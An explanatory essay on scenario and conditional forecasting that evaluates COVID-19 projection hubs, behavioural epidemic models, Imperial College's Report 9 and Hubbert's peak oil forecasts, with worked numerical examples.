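If a bank assumes a path for its rate that nobody expects, such as a constant rate while inflation is soaring, its model also has to specify whether borrowers believe the rate will follow that path. As Lucas showed with the tax credit, the same policy can have very different effects depending on how long people expect it to last.

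### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asks several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same conditions, and then combines their projections. Each early round had four scenarios. Most rounds combined two uncertainties, such as whether vaccination was high or low and whether a variant was more or less transmissible. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. By then, the hub had produced nearly 1.8 million national and state projections.

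A scenario projection can miss because the conditions did not come about or because the model was wrong about their effects. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, point out that these two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 80,000 hospital admissions if 80% of people get vaccinated. Only 70% do, and there are 80,000 admissions. The projection matches the outcome, but if 80% vaccination would have led to only 60,000 admissions, the projection was 20,000 too high.

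Howerton and colleagues first checked the assumed conditions. The 14 rounds of projections had 28 sets of assumptions, 19 of which could be compared with data. In 14 of the 19, the true value was mostly between the low and high assumptions. But they had no data to check the assumptions about distancing and similar measures, which are the conditions most likely to change when people read a projection.

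New variants were the main reason scenarios stopped being valid. In half of the rounds, a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16 weeks). The hub also took about five weeks to get from final scenarios to published results, and it cancelled one round because Omicron emerged before the release.

To judge the models, the researchers kept only the scenarios closest to reality, and only the weeks before an unanticipated variant took over. This left 31% of the original weeks of projections. They used a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. In the last two rows of the table, a ratio below 1 means that the hub did better than the comparison model:

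| Measure | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the hub's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Hub's score relative to a model that assumes no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The hub's intervals were too narrow, but the individual models' intervals were much worse, typically containing only 40 to 42% of outcomes. The comparison with four-week forecasts is unfair in both directions, because those forecasts usually had more recent data, but the hub benefited because its closest scenarios were picked after the fact.

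The hub was less good at predicting turning points. Its middle projection got the direction of the trend right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It predicted only 24% of increases, which are when hospitals most need a warning.

The hub performed worst during the Delta wave of 2021, even though its scenarios had covered the right range for how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including fading vaccine protection and people changing their behaviour after cases fell in early summer. The change in behaviour was feedback through the drivers, and the stated conditions did not cover it because they concerned vaccination and the variant. The hub did much better in the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was fairly stable.

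Scoring only the closest scenarios has serious limits. Someone has to decide how close is close enough, and a model that is accurate under the conditions that occurred may be wrong under the others. In 43% of the hub's comparisons, the selected projections did not have the best score, which suggests that some of the projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and Lessler now recommend this method only when two alternatives are impossible:

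- Rerun each model with the conditions that actually occurred in many places, and estimate how its error changes with those conditions.
- Use differences between places to estimate what would have happened in each scenario, and compare the projections with that.

They prefer the comparison between places if a good statistical model is available. But shared causes can bias it. If states with low vaccination also have older populations, for example, a simple comparison will exaggerate the effect of vaccination. Rerunning the models requires modellers to ignore everything they have learned since, even though they may have an incentive not to.

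A more recent evaluation covers one contributor of scenario models to the hub, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rather than the hub's combined projections. In August 2025, CDC projected the winter's COVID-19 admissions with and without a new variant that could partly evade immunity. According to its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the projected peak was within about a week of the real one but too high.

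No such variant had spread widely by May 2026, so a wrong guess about the variant cannot explain the error. One explanation the CDC suggested is that a large summer wave had left more people immune. If so, the model may have underestimated a balancing loop that operates in any epidemic.

### The missing probabilities

Conditional forecasts do not give the probability of each condition. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) describes projections for one winter that ranged from a 31% fall in admissions to a 55% rise, depending on variants and vaccination. A hospital that controls neither cannot tell from this range how many beds to prepare.

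The objection is weaker when the person using the forecast chooses the condition. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the hub's 19th round, which compared vaccine recommendations for the year from April 2025. In the combined projections, vaccinating only high-risk people would prevent 90,000 hospital admissions (95% interval 53,000 to 126,000) compared with no vaccination, and extending the recommendation to everyone eligible would prevent another 26,000 (14,000 to 39,000). Officials choosing between these policies need the differences, not the probability that they will choose each one. An error that adds the same number of admissions to every scenario does not affect their choice.

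For the hospital, someone can forecast the conditions separately. Suppose the chance of running out of beds is 90% without distancing and 20% with it, and there is a 30% chance that officials will impose distancing. The overall chance is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

or 69%. A plain forecast of 69% would contain the same judgement about distancing, but the hospital would not see it. With the parts published separately, the hospital can disagree with the 30%, or replace it once officials announce their decision.

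The calculation works only if the conditions cover every possibility without overlapping, and scenarios often do not. In an example from Howerton and Lessler, an airline projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel, but travel then rises by 3%. To give an overall forecast, the airline would need projections for ranges of growth, or a way to estimate earnings between the two scenarios.

The probability of a condition can also depend on what the forecaster publishes. In the example with the threshold, officials who compare the pair of numbers are certain to impose distancing. The forecaster can therefore correctly add that the chance of distancing is 100% and the overall chance of many cases is zero. But if officials go back to their old rule and look only at the overall number, they will not impose distancing, because zero is below one half, and there will be many cases. The overall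 number is safe to publish only if officials keep basing their decision on the pair.

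## Modelling how people respond to an epidemic

A forecaster can give a hospital a single forecast by adding people's response to the standard epidemic model, which leaves it out. In the extended model, rising deaths reduce contact between people, and falling deaths let contact recover.

### The SEIR model

The SEIR model divides a population into four groups: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; exposed people, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people; and removed people, who have recovered or died. Their shares of the population are s, e, i and r. Each day:

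1. A share βsi of the population moves from susceptible to exposed. The transmission rate β combines how many people an infectious person meets and how often a meeting passes on the disease.
2. A share e/L moves from exposed to infectious, where L is the average number of days before an infected person can infect others.
3. A share i/D moves from infectious to removed, where D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious.

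When everyone is susceptible, each infectious person infects βD others on average. This is the basic reproduction number, R₀. As people become immune, the effective reproduction number, R = βDs, falls. Infections grow while R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

Suppose β is 0.25 and D is 10 days, so R₀ is 2.5. In a town of a million people with 1,000 infectious and nearly everyone else susceptible, about 250 people catch the disease each day and 100 stop being infectious. Once only 400,000 people are still susceptible, every 1,000 infectious people cause only 100 new infections a day, enough to replace those who recover. R is then 1, and the wave peaks with 60% of the town having caught the disease. Many people are still infectious at the peak and go on infecting others during the decline, so about 89% of the town has caught the disease by the end.

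With β fixed, the basic model can produce only one wave. It assumes that recovered people stay immune, so the susceptible share never rises, and once R drops below 1 it stays there. The only balancing loop is the shortage of people left to infect, which becomes strong only after a large part of the population has been ill.

### Letting transmission fall as deaths rise

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, add a second balancing loop. In their model, SEIRb (the b stands for behaviour), the transmission rate is

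β = β₀w/(1 + αf′)^γ

where β₀ is the rate when nobody is responding and w is an adjustment for the weather. Perceived risk, f′, is the recent death rate, smoothed because people take time to notice a change. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people respond. The formula covers government orders and private caution together.

For an example, take the town's R₀ of 2.5, ignore the weather, and let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, with f′ in deaths per million people per day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible:

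| Perceived deaths per million per day | Transmission compared with normal | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.5 |

Infections stop growing when perceived deaths reach three per million. But people who are already infected continue to die over the following weeks, and public perception lags behind actual deaths, so perceived deaths rise past three per million and R falls below 1. Deaths then decline. People stay cautious for a while, then relax as the danger seems to pass, which raises R above 1 again and starts the next wave. Balancing loops with long delays usually behave this way. SEIRb has separate delays for rising and falling risk, because people may take precautions faster than they drop them.

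The same loop pulls R towards 1. Deaths rise when R is well above 1, until people cut their contacts, and fall when it is well below 1, until people resume them. Immunity slowly lowers the level of deaths at which R equals 1. Once 20% of the town is immune, this happens at two perceived deaths per million instead of three.

*Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* (Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah, 2023) reached a similar result with a different rule. In its model, people control how fast their contacts change in response to both the number of cases and its recent growth. The model has three fitted parameters, yet its forecasts of US cases one to four weeks ahead were often about as good as those from the CDC's combination of more than 30 models. With the parameters fitted to US states, modelled cases settled at a level above zero.

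### A year of US death forecasts

To develop SEIRb, Rahmandad and colleagues first looked for what accurate models had in common. They collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, which teams had submitted between April 2020 and March 2021 to a forecast hub working with the CDC. The forecasts covered 57 places and extended up to 20 weeks ahead.

Curve-fitting and machine-learning models did better than most SEIR-type models when forecasting up to four or five weeks ahead, and worse beyond that. The best group on average, at short and long range, was SEIR-type models that reset their numbers of exposed and infectious people to match the latest data before forecasting. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because more careful teams were more likely to reset their models.

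The models differed most in how they handled future behaviour. Some assumed current restrictions would continue, while others let R drift back to a trend. The researchers could find only one model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, that made the response depend on its own projections. It switched restrictions on when projected deaths passed eight per million people per day.

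Many of the 61 models did worse than a forecast that deaths would stay as they were. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this by the pull towards R = 1. When R is 1, infections hardly change, and neither do deaths a few weeks later, so a flat line implicitly allows for people's response, unlike a model that projects a steep rise or fall without one. It may also help that a flat line cannot produce the enormous errors of a mistaken exponential curve. The best models still beat the flat line at every forecast range, but their advantage stopped growing beyond 12 weeks ahead.

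In their second study, the researchers built the promising features into a model, SEIRb, and tested them by removing them one at a time. The model did not include vaccines, variants, age groups or travel. For each of 46 weekly dates, they fitted the model to earlier data and projected deaths up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 states and territories, which gave 46,116 comparisons with the real figures.

SEIRb beat the median forecast of all the models, which is usually hard to beat, and ranked second among individual models beyond five weeks. Without the behavioural loop, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. Resetting helped for about eight weeks, and the weather adjustment helped mainly at long range.

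SEIRb had an advantage in the ranking because its designers built it after the fact. Each projection used only data from before its date, but the designers knew that the pandemic had come in waves, and they concede that hindsight probably helped. The comparison of SEIRb with and without the loop is fairer, since both versions had the same designers, although hindsight may have guided the choice of loop. The comparisons are also not independent, because states went through many of the same waves, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of separate tests. A model that got the autumn peak right by luck would score well in dozens of states at once. The data end before Delta and before mass vaccination had much effect.

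People's response to an epidemic matters most at turning points, which forecasters have struggled to predict. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, compared seven models that covered many countries. The models' median error in dating the peak of daily deaths was 8 days for forecasts one week ahead and 29 days for forecasts eight weeks ahead. Errors in total deaths look more modest, at 27% after 12 weeks for forecasts made in October 2020, but the total includes deaths from before the forecast, which lowers the percentage error.

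### Why the response is hard to estimate

Early in an epidemic, the data contain little information about how people will respond. Suppose perceived deaths in the town have reached only 0.05 per million per day. R is then 2.44 if α is 0.5 and 2.38 if α is 1, a difference too small to detect in real data. But infections stop growing at 3 perceived deaths per million per day if α is 0.5, and at 1.5 if α is 1.

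Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, used SEIRb to generate 100 artificial epidemics, then tried to recover the parameters from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. They recovered the basic transmission rate well from 60 days of data, but their estimates of how strongly and how quickly people responded were unreliable until the first wave had passed. Varying the delay in people's reactions from 20 to 200 days changed these results little, because a slower reaction also lengthens the first wave.

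They then projected deaths for the following year. The table compares the errors with those of SEIRb after 60 days:

| Days of data | SEIRb, fitted to deaths | SEIRb, fitted to deaths and contacts | SEIR, fitted to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (baseline) | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| 120 | 36% lower | 79% lower | 93% higher |
| 365 | 82% lower | 82% lower | 36% lower |

After 60 days, the plain SEIR model does slightly better than the model that generated the data, because it has fewer unknowns to get wrong. It fits the early deaths well but then projects a single wave that is far too large, so a team that judged it by its early fit would trust it just before it failed. Contact data, such as surveys or phone records, are most valuable around the first peak, and even small samples help. Real forecasters face a harder task because they do not know the true model and their data contain errors.

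More data may not reveal the right formula for how transmission falls as deaths rise. Suppose two rules both halve transmission when daily deaths per million, f′, reach five. Under the first, transmission halves again with every five additional daily deaths per million. Under the second, transmission is 1/(1 + f′/5) of normal. Between zero and five deaths, the rules never differ by more than about four percentage points, so they fit a mild wave almost equally well. At 20 deaths, the first cuts transmission to 6% of normal and the second to 20%. A forecaster who has seen only mild waves therefore has little basis for choosing between them, even though the choice matters most in a severe wave.

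Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted three such rules to deaths in 20 US locations during the first wave in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*. All three rules gave similar estimates of R₀, and each fitted better than constant transmission in at least 18 of the locations. The locations all had a clear rise and fall in deaths, and the researchers fitted past data rather than forecasting.

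Compared with one of the behavioural models, the constant model underestimated R₀ in all 20 locations, by a median of 1.26, yet overestimated the share of people who would eventually be infected, by a median of three percentage points. Its R₀ was too low because it fits a single transmission rate to both the fast early growth and the slower later spread, and that rate falls between the two. It overestimated infections because it assumes people never become more careful, so the wave can end only when enough of them have been infected.

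### Three models from 2026

Few researchers test behavioural models on data not used to fit them. A 2024 review of COVID-19 models that include a behavioural response found that 68% of studies fitted their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened (cited in Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*).

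Their own model treats caution as a choice with costs and benefits. A share x of people follow distancing advice, which reduces transmission to β₀(1 − x). The share grows when following the advice pays better than ignoring it, and the payoffs depend on how many people are infected. The researchers estimated the payoffs from hospital data for four US states in the first year of the pandemic, and compared the model with a seasonal SEIR model that had no response. With 120 days of data, the median errors, in infectious people per 10,000, were:

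| State | Next 60 days, with response | Next 60 days, without | Next 90 days, with response | Next 90 days, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Arizona | 5.1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| California | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Colorado | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

In Texas, Arizona and California, the seasonal model predicted that infections would quickly die away, but they rose again. In Colorado, the seasons alone were enough to produce the next wave, so modelling people's response added almost nothing. This was a limited test, with only four states and one weak competing model. The estimated payoffs were also unstable. With 90 days of data from Texas, following the advice seemed to be the better choice during a severe outbreak, whatever other people did. With 120 days, it seemed better only if enough others ignored the advice, and with 150 days it again seemed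 better whatever others did.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of a response formula. The method starts from diaries in which French people recorded their contacts before the pandemic. Each week, the language model receives a diary along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selects which contacts that person would keep. The selected contacts determine how much the age groups mix in an SEIR-type model. The hospital admissions projected by the SEIR-type model then go into the next week's prompt, where they can affect which contacts are kept.

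The researchers made four-week forecasts from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, using GPT-4o mini. Their system averaged 1,298 on the type of score used to judge the US scenario hub (lower is better). The same epidemic model with contacts estimated from mobility data scored 2,443, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. One week ahead, the system was no better than the best statistical method, so its advantage came entirely from longer forecasts. The mobility version was at a disadvantage because it had to hold contacts at their latest level.

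The largest errors came in forecasts that extended into France's second lockdown. The system held restrictions constant in its forecasts, so it modelled the public's response to an epidemic but not the government's. When restrictions tightened, its projected number of contacts was 50% too high by the fourth week, compared with its own estimate once the new rules were included.

A language model may also reproduce facts about the pandemic from its training data instead of predicting them. The researchers removed dates and the name of the disease from the prompts, and found that including them made little difference. They acknowledge that only a test on a new epidemic can show whether the model is relying on its training data in this way.

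*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits the response to an epidemic into separate factors for official restrictions, media coverage and people's compliance, and multiplies the basic transmission rate by each. If restrictions cut transmission by 30%, coverage by 10% and compliance by 40%, transmission falls to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38%, of its basic rate. A neural network learns the compliance factor under three constraints: compliance cannot fall as risk rises, it must change smoothly, and it can change only by a limited amount each day.

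The constraints are meant to keep the model's forecasts plausible under conditions absent from its training data. In one test, the researchers trained models on data with mild restrictions and then tested them under a strict lockdown. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%. The error of a neural network without an epidemic model rose by 1,142%, although that network had been the most accurate before the lockdown. However, SL-BiLEM takes restrictions as an input, so it does not predict when a government will act.

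There is less evidence of how well the model works on real outbreaks. It had the lowest errors for a cruise ship and a boarding school, but each of those records covers only 14 days, too short to include a second wave. In Illinois schools, a simple SEIR model that cut transmission once cases passed a threshold did slightly better, with an average error of 6.9 against 7.1. Case counts alone are also not enough to tell whether the split between restrictions, coverage and compliance is right, since many combinations multiply to the same 38%.

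### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. Their model, CovidSim, simulated individuals who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community.

The model projected millions of deaths in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. The team also modelled "mitigation", meaning measures that slow an epidemic without stopping it. Report 9 projected that even the best mitigation package would leave peak demand for critical-care beds at about eight times what hospitals in Britain and the United States could provide in an emergency. The team concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, meaning measures strong enough to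 make infections fall.

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, examine what the report may have changed. First, it may have changed the advice that scientists gave. On 9 March, the UK government's scientific advisory group recommended slowing the epidemic but left open which measures to use. It discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it advised that schools had to close at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that the paper's graph of beds needed against beds available may have been the first time some members saw the size of the gap.

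Second, it affected policy. The UK government dropped its mitigation strategy immediately after the report came out and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. The government said the modelling had "informed policymaking in the UK and other countries". The timing is strong evidence of some influence, but the advice had already begun to become stricter by 9 March and the outbreak was getting worse every day, so the report may have brought forward a lockdown that would have come anyway.

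Third, it may have changed behaviour directly, though van Basshuysen and colleagues call this more speculative. In many places, people cut their contacts before governments ordered them to. Fear also affects how people follow a rule. For a long time, Germany let a household meet one additional person at a time. Someone could obey by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend all winter, but the virus would spread very differently in the two cases. A frightening projection might lead people to keep seeing the same friend instead of different ones.

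A model such as SEIRb includes people's response to deaths but not to a published forecast. A modeller could include both by making perceived risk depend on both. Suppose people in the invented town give a published forecast a weight of 25% and recent deaths a weight of 75%. Recent deaths are one per million per day, and the forecast is nine. Perceived risk is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, which brings R down to 1 while deaths are still low. Without the forecast, R would be 1.7. The weight would be hard to estimate, because forecasts and deaths usually rise together.

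Critics called Report 9 too pessimistic because deaths came nowhere near its figures for an epidemic without measures. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that those figures applied only if no measures were taken, which is not what happened. By prompting action, the report changed which of its scenarios came closest to reality, but this does not make any of the scenarios wrong. Many readers missed the condition. Even Rahmandad and colleagues, who are epidemic modellers, list the report among early models that "predicted millions of deaths".

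The reply is a defence of the report's accuracy, but the scenario without measures is still a poor guide to what would have happened without a lockdown, because it also assumed that people would not protect themselves as deaths rose. They almost certainly would have, so subtracting actual deaths from projected ones exaggerates how many lives the lockdown saved. Friedman and colleagues propose judging such models by whether they correctly predict the difference in outcomes between policies, but concede that the outcome of the policy not chosen is hard to assess.

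Researchers can check a model's calculations, but this does not establish that its assumptions were right. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files that reproduce the report's main UK tables. CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else reruns the computations, certified them. Later analysis found the results especially sensitive to how far distancing reduces contact, which depends partly on how seriously people take projections like these.

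In autumn 2020, during a second wave, the government's scientific advisers called with increasing urgency for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, again on the basis of modelling. The government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been the controversy over the Imperial projections, which critics believed were exaggerated.

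## Modelling how prices and technology respond to scarcity: peak oil

In the basic epidemic model, growth stops only when too few people are left to infect. The best-known method for forecasting oil output works the same way, with barrels in the ground in place of susceptible people. It leaves out how people respond as oil becomes scarce, such as by drilling in harder places, inventing new methods and using less.

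### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the method to an oil-industry meeting in Texas in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) reasoned that the output of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of annual output, the area under the curve is the total amount ever produced, U. Knowing U therefore limits the curves one can draw.

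Hubbert drew the production curves on a grid. On the US graph, each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels, so with a total of 150 billion, the area under the curve could cover only six rectangles. Past production had filled two. Output was still rising, and the decline had to be slow because old fields empty gradually, so output could grow for only a few more years.

Hubbert later put the method into an equation, in which cumulative output follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

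dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Q is the amount produced so far, dQ/dt is annual output, and k is the initial growth rate. As Q rises, the remaining share, 1 − Q/U, shrinks and slows growth. Output peaks at kU/4 a year, when half of U has been produced, and then falls as fast as it rose. The time until the peak is ln((U − Q)/Q)/k.

By the start of 1956, the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil and was adding 2.42 billion a year. If U is 150 billion, these figures imply a k of 7.1% and a peak in late 1964. If U is 200 billion, k is 6.25% and the peak comes in 1972. Hubbert's hand-drawn curves peaked at about 1965 and 1970. The extra 50 billion barrels, as much oil as eight East Texas fields, delayed the peak by only a few years because output was growing so fast.

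| Forecast | Hubbert's peak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US, U = 150 billion barrels | About 1965 | Output rose until 1970 |
| US, U = 200 billion | About 1970, at 3 billion barrels a year | Output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion, but passed that level in 2018 |
| World, U = 1,250 billion | About 2000, at two and a half times the 1955 rate | Output in 2000 was more than four times the 1955 rate and still rising |

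The figures of 3 and 3.5 billion come from Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Hubbert considered 150 billion the best estimate, but his famous successful forecast came from the higher alternative.

The decline went less well. Here is US crude output in millions of barrels a day, with the equation fitted to the 1956 figures and U at 200 billion. The actual figures are those of the US Energy Information Administration:

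| Year | Equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 1985 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| 2008 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 1.2 | 13.6 |

Most of the growth in US oil production after 2008 came from shale. Companies drilled sideways through dense rock and cracked it with high-pressure fluid, which released oil that earlier wells could not reach. The United States has now produced more than 250 billion barrels, so even Hubbert's higher estimate of total production was too low.

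### Why the recoverable total moves

U is the part of the oil in the ground that companies will find worth extracting, which depends on the price and the methods available. Hubbert noted that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground.

Estimates of U were already rising in 1956. Hubbert started from another geologist's figure of 110 billion barrels for the US mainland, which assumed the methods of about 1948, and increased it to 130 billion partly because recovery had improved since then. New discoveries had raised the estimate for the Middle East from 155 to 375 billion barrels within a few years.

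Hubbert's paper even contains a case in which technology produced a second peak. Oil companies in Illinois first explored by studying rocks at the surface, but glacial debris covered most of the state. Within about five years they had found nearly everything this method could find, and output then declined for a quarter-century. In 1937 they began exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 output had reached a much higher peak.

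Hubbert considered such improvements but argued that better recovery would come too slowly to affect the date of the US peak much within 10 or 15 years. This is a legitimate reason to leave out a balancing loop, since its delay was longer than the forecast period. But the world forecast extended more than 40 years, which was long enough for the loop to take effect.

To see how much a change in U matters, suppose k is 6% and output has just peaked, so that Q is half of U. A higher price then makes deposits profitable that raise U by half. Q is now a third of the new total, and the time to the new peak is

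ln((1.5 − 0.5)/0.5)/0.06 = ln 2/0.06 ≈ 11.6 years

The equation also makes output jump by a third instantly, which is impossible because companies need years to drill wells and lay pipelines. If output instead continues smoothly from its old peak, k falls to 4.5%. The new peak then comes 15.4 years later and is only 12.5% higher.

If U keeps rising, output may never peak. With k at 6% and U growing by 2% a year, cumulative output settles at two-thirds of U, and annual output grows by 2% a year for as long as U does. Cumulative output can therefore pass half of U without annual output peaking. U cannot grow forever, but the equation cannot be used to predict when it will stop.

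A forecaster cannot fix this by picking a very large U. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists US estimates from the decade after Hubbert's talk, including one of 590 billion barrels that a senior government geologist called conservative in 1962. With that estimate and the 1956 data, the same equation gives a peak of 20 million barrels a day in about 2002. That forecast would have been a far worse guide than Hubbert's curve for the next 40 years.

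### Putting the response into the model

The simplest model with a price response uses a supply curve, which ranks deposits from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose a country has 100 billion barrels that cost less than $40 each to produce and another 50 billion that cost between $40 and $80. If the price rises from $40 to $80, U grows by half, from 100 to 150 billion barrels, as in the example above. The price is endogenous if the model raises it until supply meets demand.

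A supply curve shows which deposits are worth developing, but not how soon companies will develop them or how inventions will change the costs. System-dynamics models, which track quantities as they build up and drain away, include the delays in development. They typically track undiscovered oil, known reserves and wells under construction separately. A shortage raises the price, companies use the extra revenue to explore, and the new oil arrives years later.

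Delays in adding capacity can turn an oil shortage into a glut. Suppose demand is 100 million barrels a day, capacity is 95 million, and new projects take four years. Each year, companies see a gap of 5 million and start enough projects to fill it, without counting what others have already begun. The first projects close the gap in year four, but three more years' worth are still under construction, so capacity reaches 115 million even if companies start no more. Real companies watch their rivals, so this example exaggerates the overshoot, but oil has gone through repeated booms and busts of this kind.

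In 1990, Pål Davidsen, John Sterman and George Richardson published a model of the US oil industry that made exploration, technology, recovery and demand all endogenous. In such a model, oil production can follow a bell-shaped curve even if no one assumed that shape. Cheap oil encourages use, depletion raises costs, and better technology offsets some of the rise until the remaining oil becomes too expensive.

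Hybrid models keep a geological curve and estimate how economic conditions push output above or below it. In 2001, Robert Kaufmann and Cutler Cleveland applied this approach to US output outside Alaska and Hawaii. They found that output depended on the oil price, the cost of production and the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that for decades limited how much Texan wells could pump. In their view, these three factors happened to change in ways that made output roughly follow Hubbert's bell curve. If any of them had changed differently, output might not have peaked in 1970.

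### How the models have performed

There are few fair comparisons between these models and Hubbert curves. Kaufmann and Cleveland explained past output using prices they already knew. A forecaster using the same model in 1956 would have had to predict the price of oil, which is at least as hard as predicting output.

Models that generate their own price forecasts also have a poor record. In 1994, Hillard Huntington reviewed oil-price forecasts that modellers had made in 1980, after two large price shocks. The forecasts were far too high. Up to 1986, most of the error came from wrong assumptions about economic growth and about supply from countries outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel. After that, how the models represented demand's response to prices became a serious problem. A model can therefore include the right feedback loops and still fail because it has their strengths wrong.

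In 1985, Sterman and Richardson tested Hubbert's method on a simulated history of world oil, generated by a system-dynamics model, in which they knew the true total. Hubbert's method estimated that total fairly accurately about two decades before the peak, while the method behind the US government's high estimates overshot. But the simulation shared Hubbert's assumption of a fixed stock of oil and included no surprise on the scale of shale.

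The shape of the curve is less reliable on real data. In 2007, Adam Brandt fitted six kinds of curve to output from 139 oil-producing regions. Many regions did not follow a neat bell curve, and output usually fell much more slowly than it had risen. This matches the US record, where output was well above the equation's prediction by 1985, long before the shale boom.

The short horizon helped the 1970 forecast succeed, because the date moves little when U changes by a third. Output had also been growing quickly from a base that was already a large share of U, and no new method arrived in time to matter. The equation added little, since Hubbert's hand-drawn curve came closer to the right year than the equation did.

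### Responses to prices and responses to warnings

Higher prices and public warnings of scarcity usually arrive together, but the evidence for a response to prices is much stronger.

Soren Anderson, Ryan Kellogg and Stephen Salant found in 2018 that output from existing Texas wells does not respond to the oil price, while the drilling of new wells responds strongly. Richard Newell and Brian Prest estimated in 2019 that a 10% price rise leads to about 11% more oil from new conventional wells and 12% more from new shale wells. Because a new shale well produces much more oil at first than a conventional one, they estimated from simulations that shale made the response of US supply about six times larger in barrels. Output also responds to falling prices. After the price collapsed in late 2014, US output fell by about a million barrels a day between early 2015 and mid-2016.

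However, output can respond weakly to high prices for a long time. Between 1973 and 1981, the oil price rose roughly tenfold and US companies drilled record numbers of wells, yet US output outside Alaska fell from about 9 million barrels a day in 1973 to 7 million in 1985. A model fitted to those years would have shown almost no benefit from high prices and failed to predict the shale boom. One fitted to the boom might overestimate how much high prices will raise output once the best shale is gone.

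Shale oil production depended on earlier technology as well as high prices. Drillers in Texas spent much of the 1980s and 1990s learning to fracture gas-bearing shale, when fuel was fairly cheap, and they built partly on government research from the 1970s. Higher oil prices after 2003 then made it worthwhile to apply the methods to oil. The price response in a model therefore depends on inventions whose timing the price does not determine.

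The years after 1956 come closest to a test of a warning's effect, because Hubbert's forecast was public while oil stayed cheap. The number of wells that US companies drilled each year fell by about half between 1956 and 1971, so the warning did not set off a rush to drill. But many experts did not believe it. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes a sharp conflict over the forecasts between Hubbert and Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, which lasted into the 1970s. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a trusted warning would do.

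By the time Congress passed fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, US oil output had peaked, Arab exporters had imposed an embargo and oil prices had quadrupled. Fear of future scarcity probably contributed to the law, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the queues at petrol stations.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A trusted forecast of shortage raises the expected price, which makes exploration more attractive but also gives owners of oil a reason to leave it in the ground and sell later. To measure the effect, a forecaster could look at oil futures (contracts for later delivery) just after an official body unexpectedly revised its resource estimate. That would capture the response of traders, but not the slower response of drillers and inventors.

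### What Hubbert's defenders can still claim

Hubbert correctly predicted the year of the first US peak in oil production 14 years ahead, when government geologists were publishing estimates of total recoverable oil several times as large as his. After the peak, the country became steadily more dependent on imports, as the forecast implied. Output did not pass its 1970 level until almost half a century later, when a new technology made it possible.

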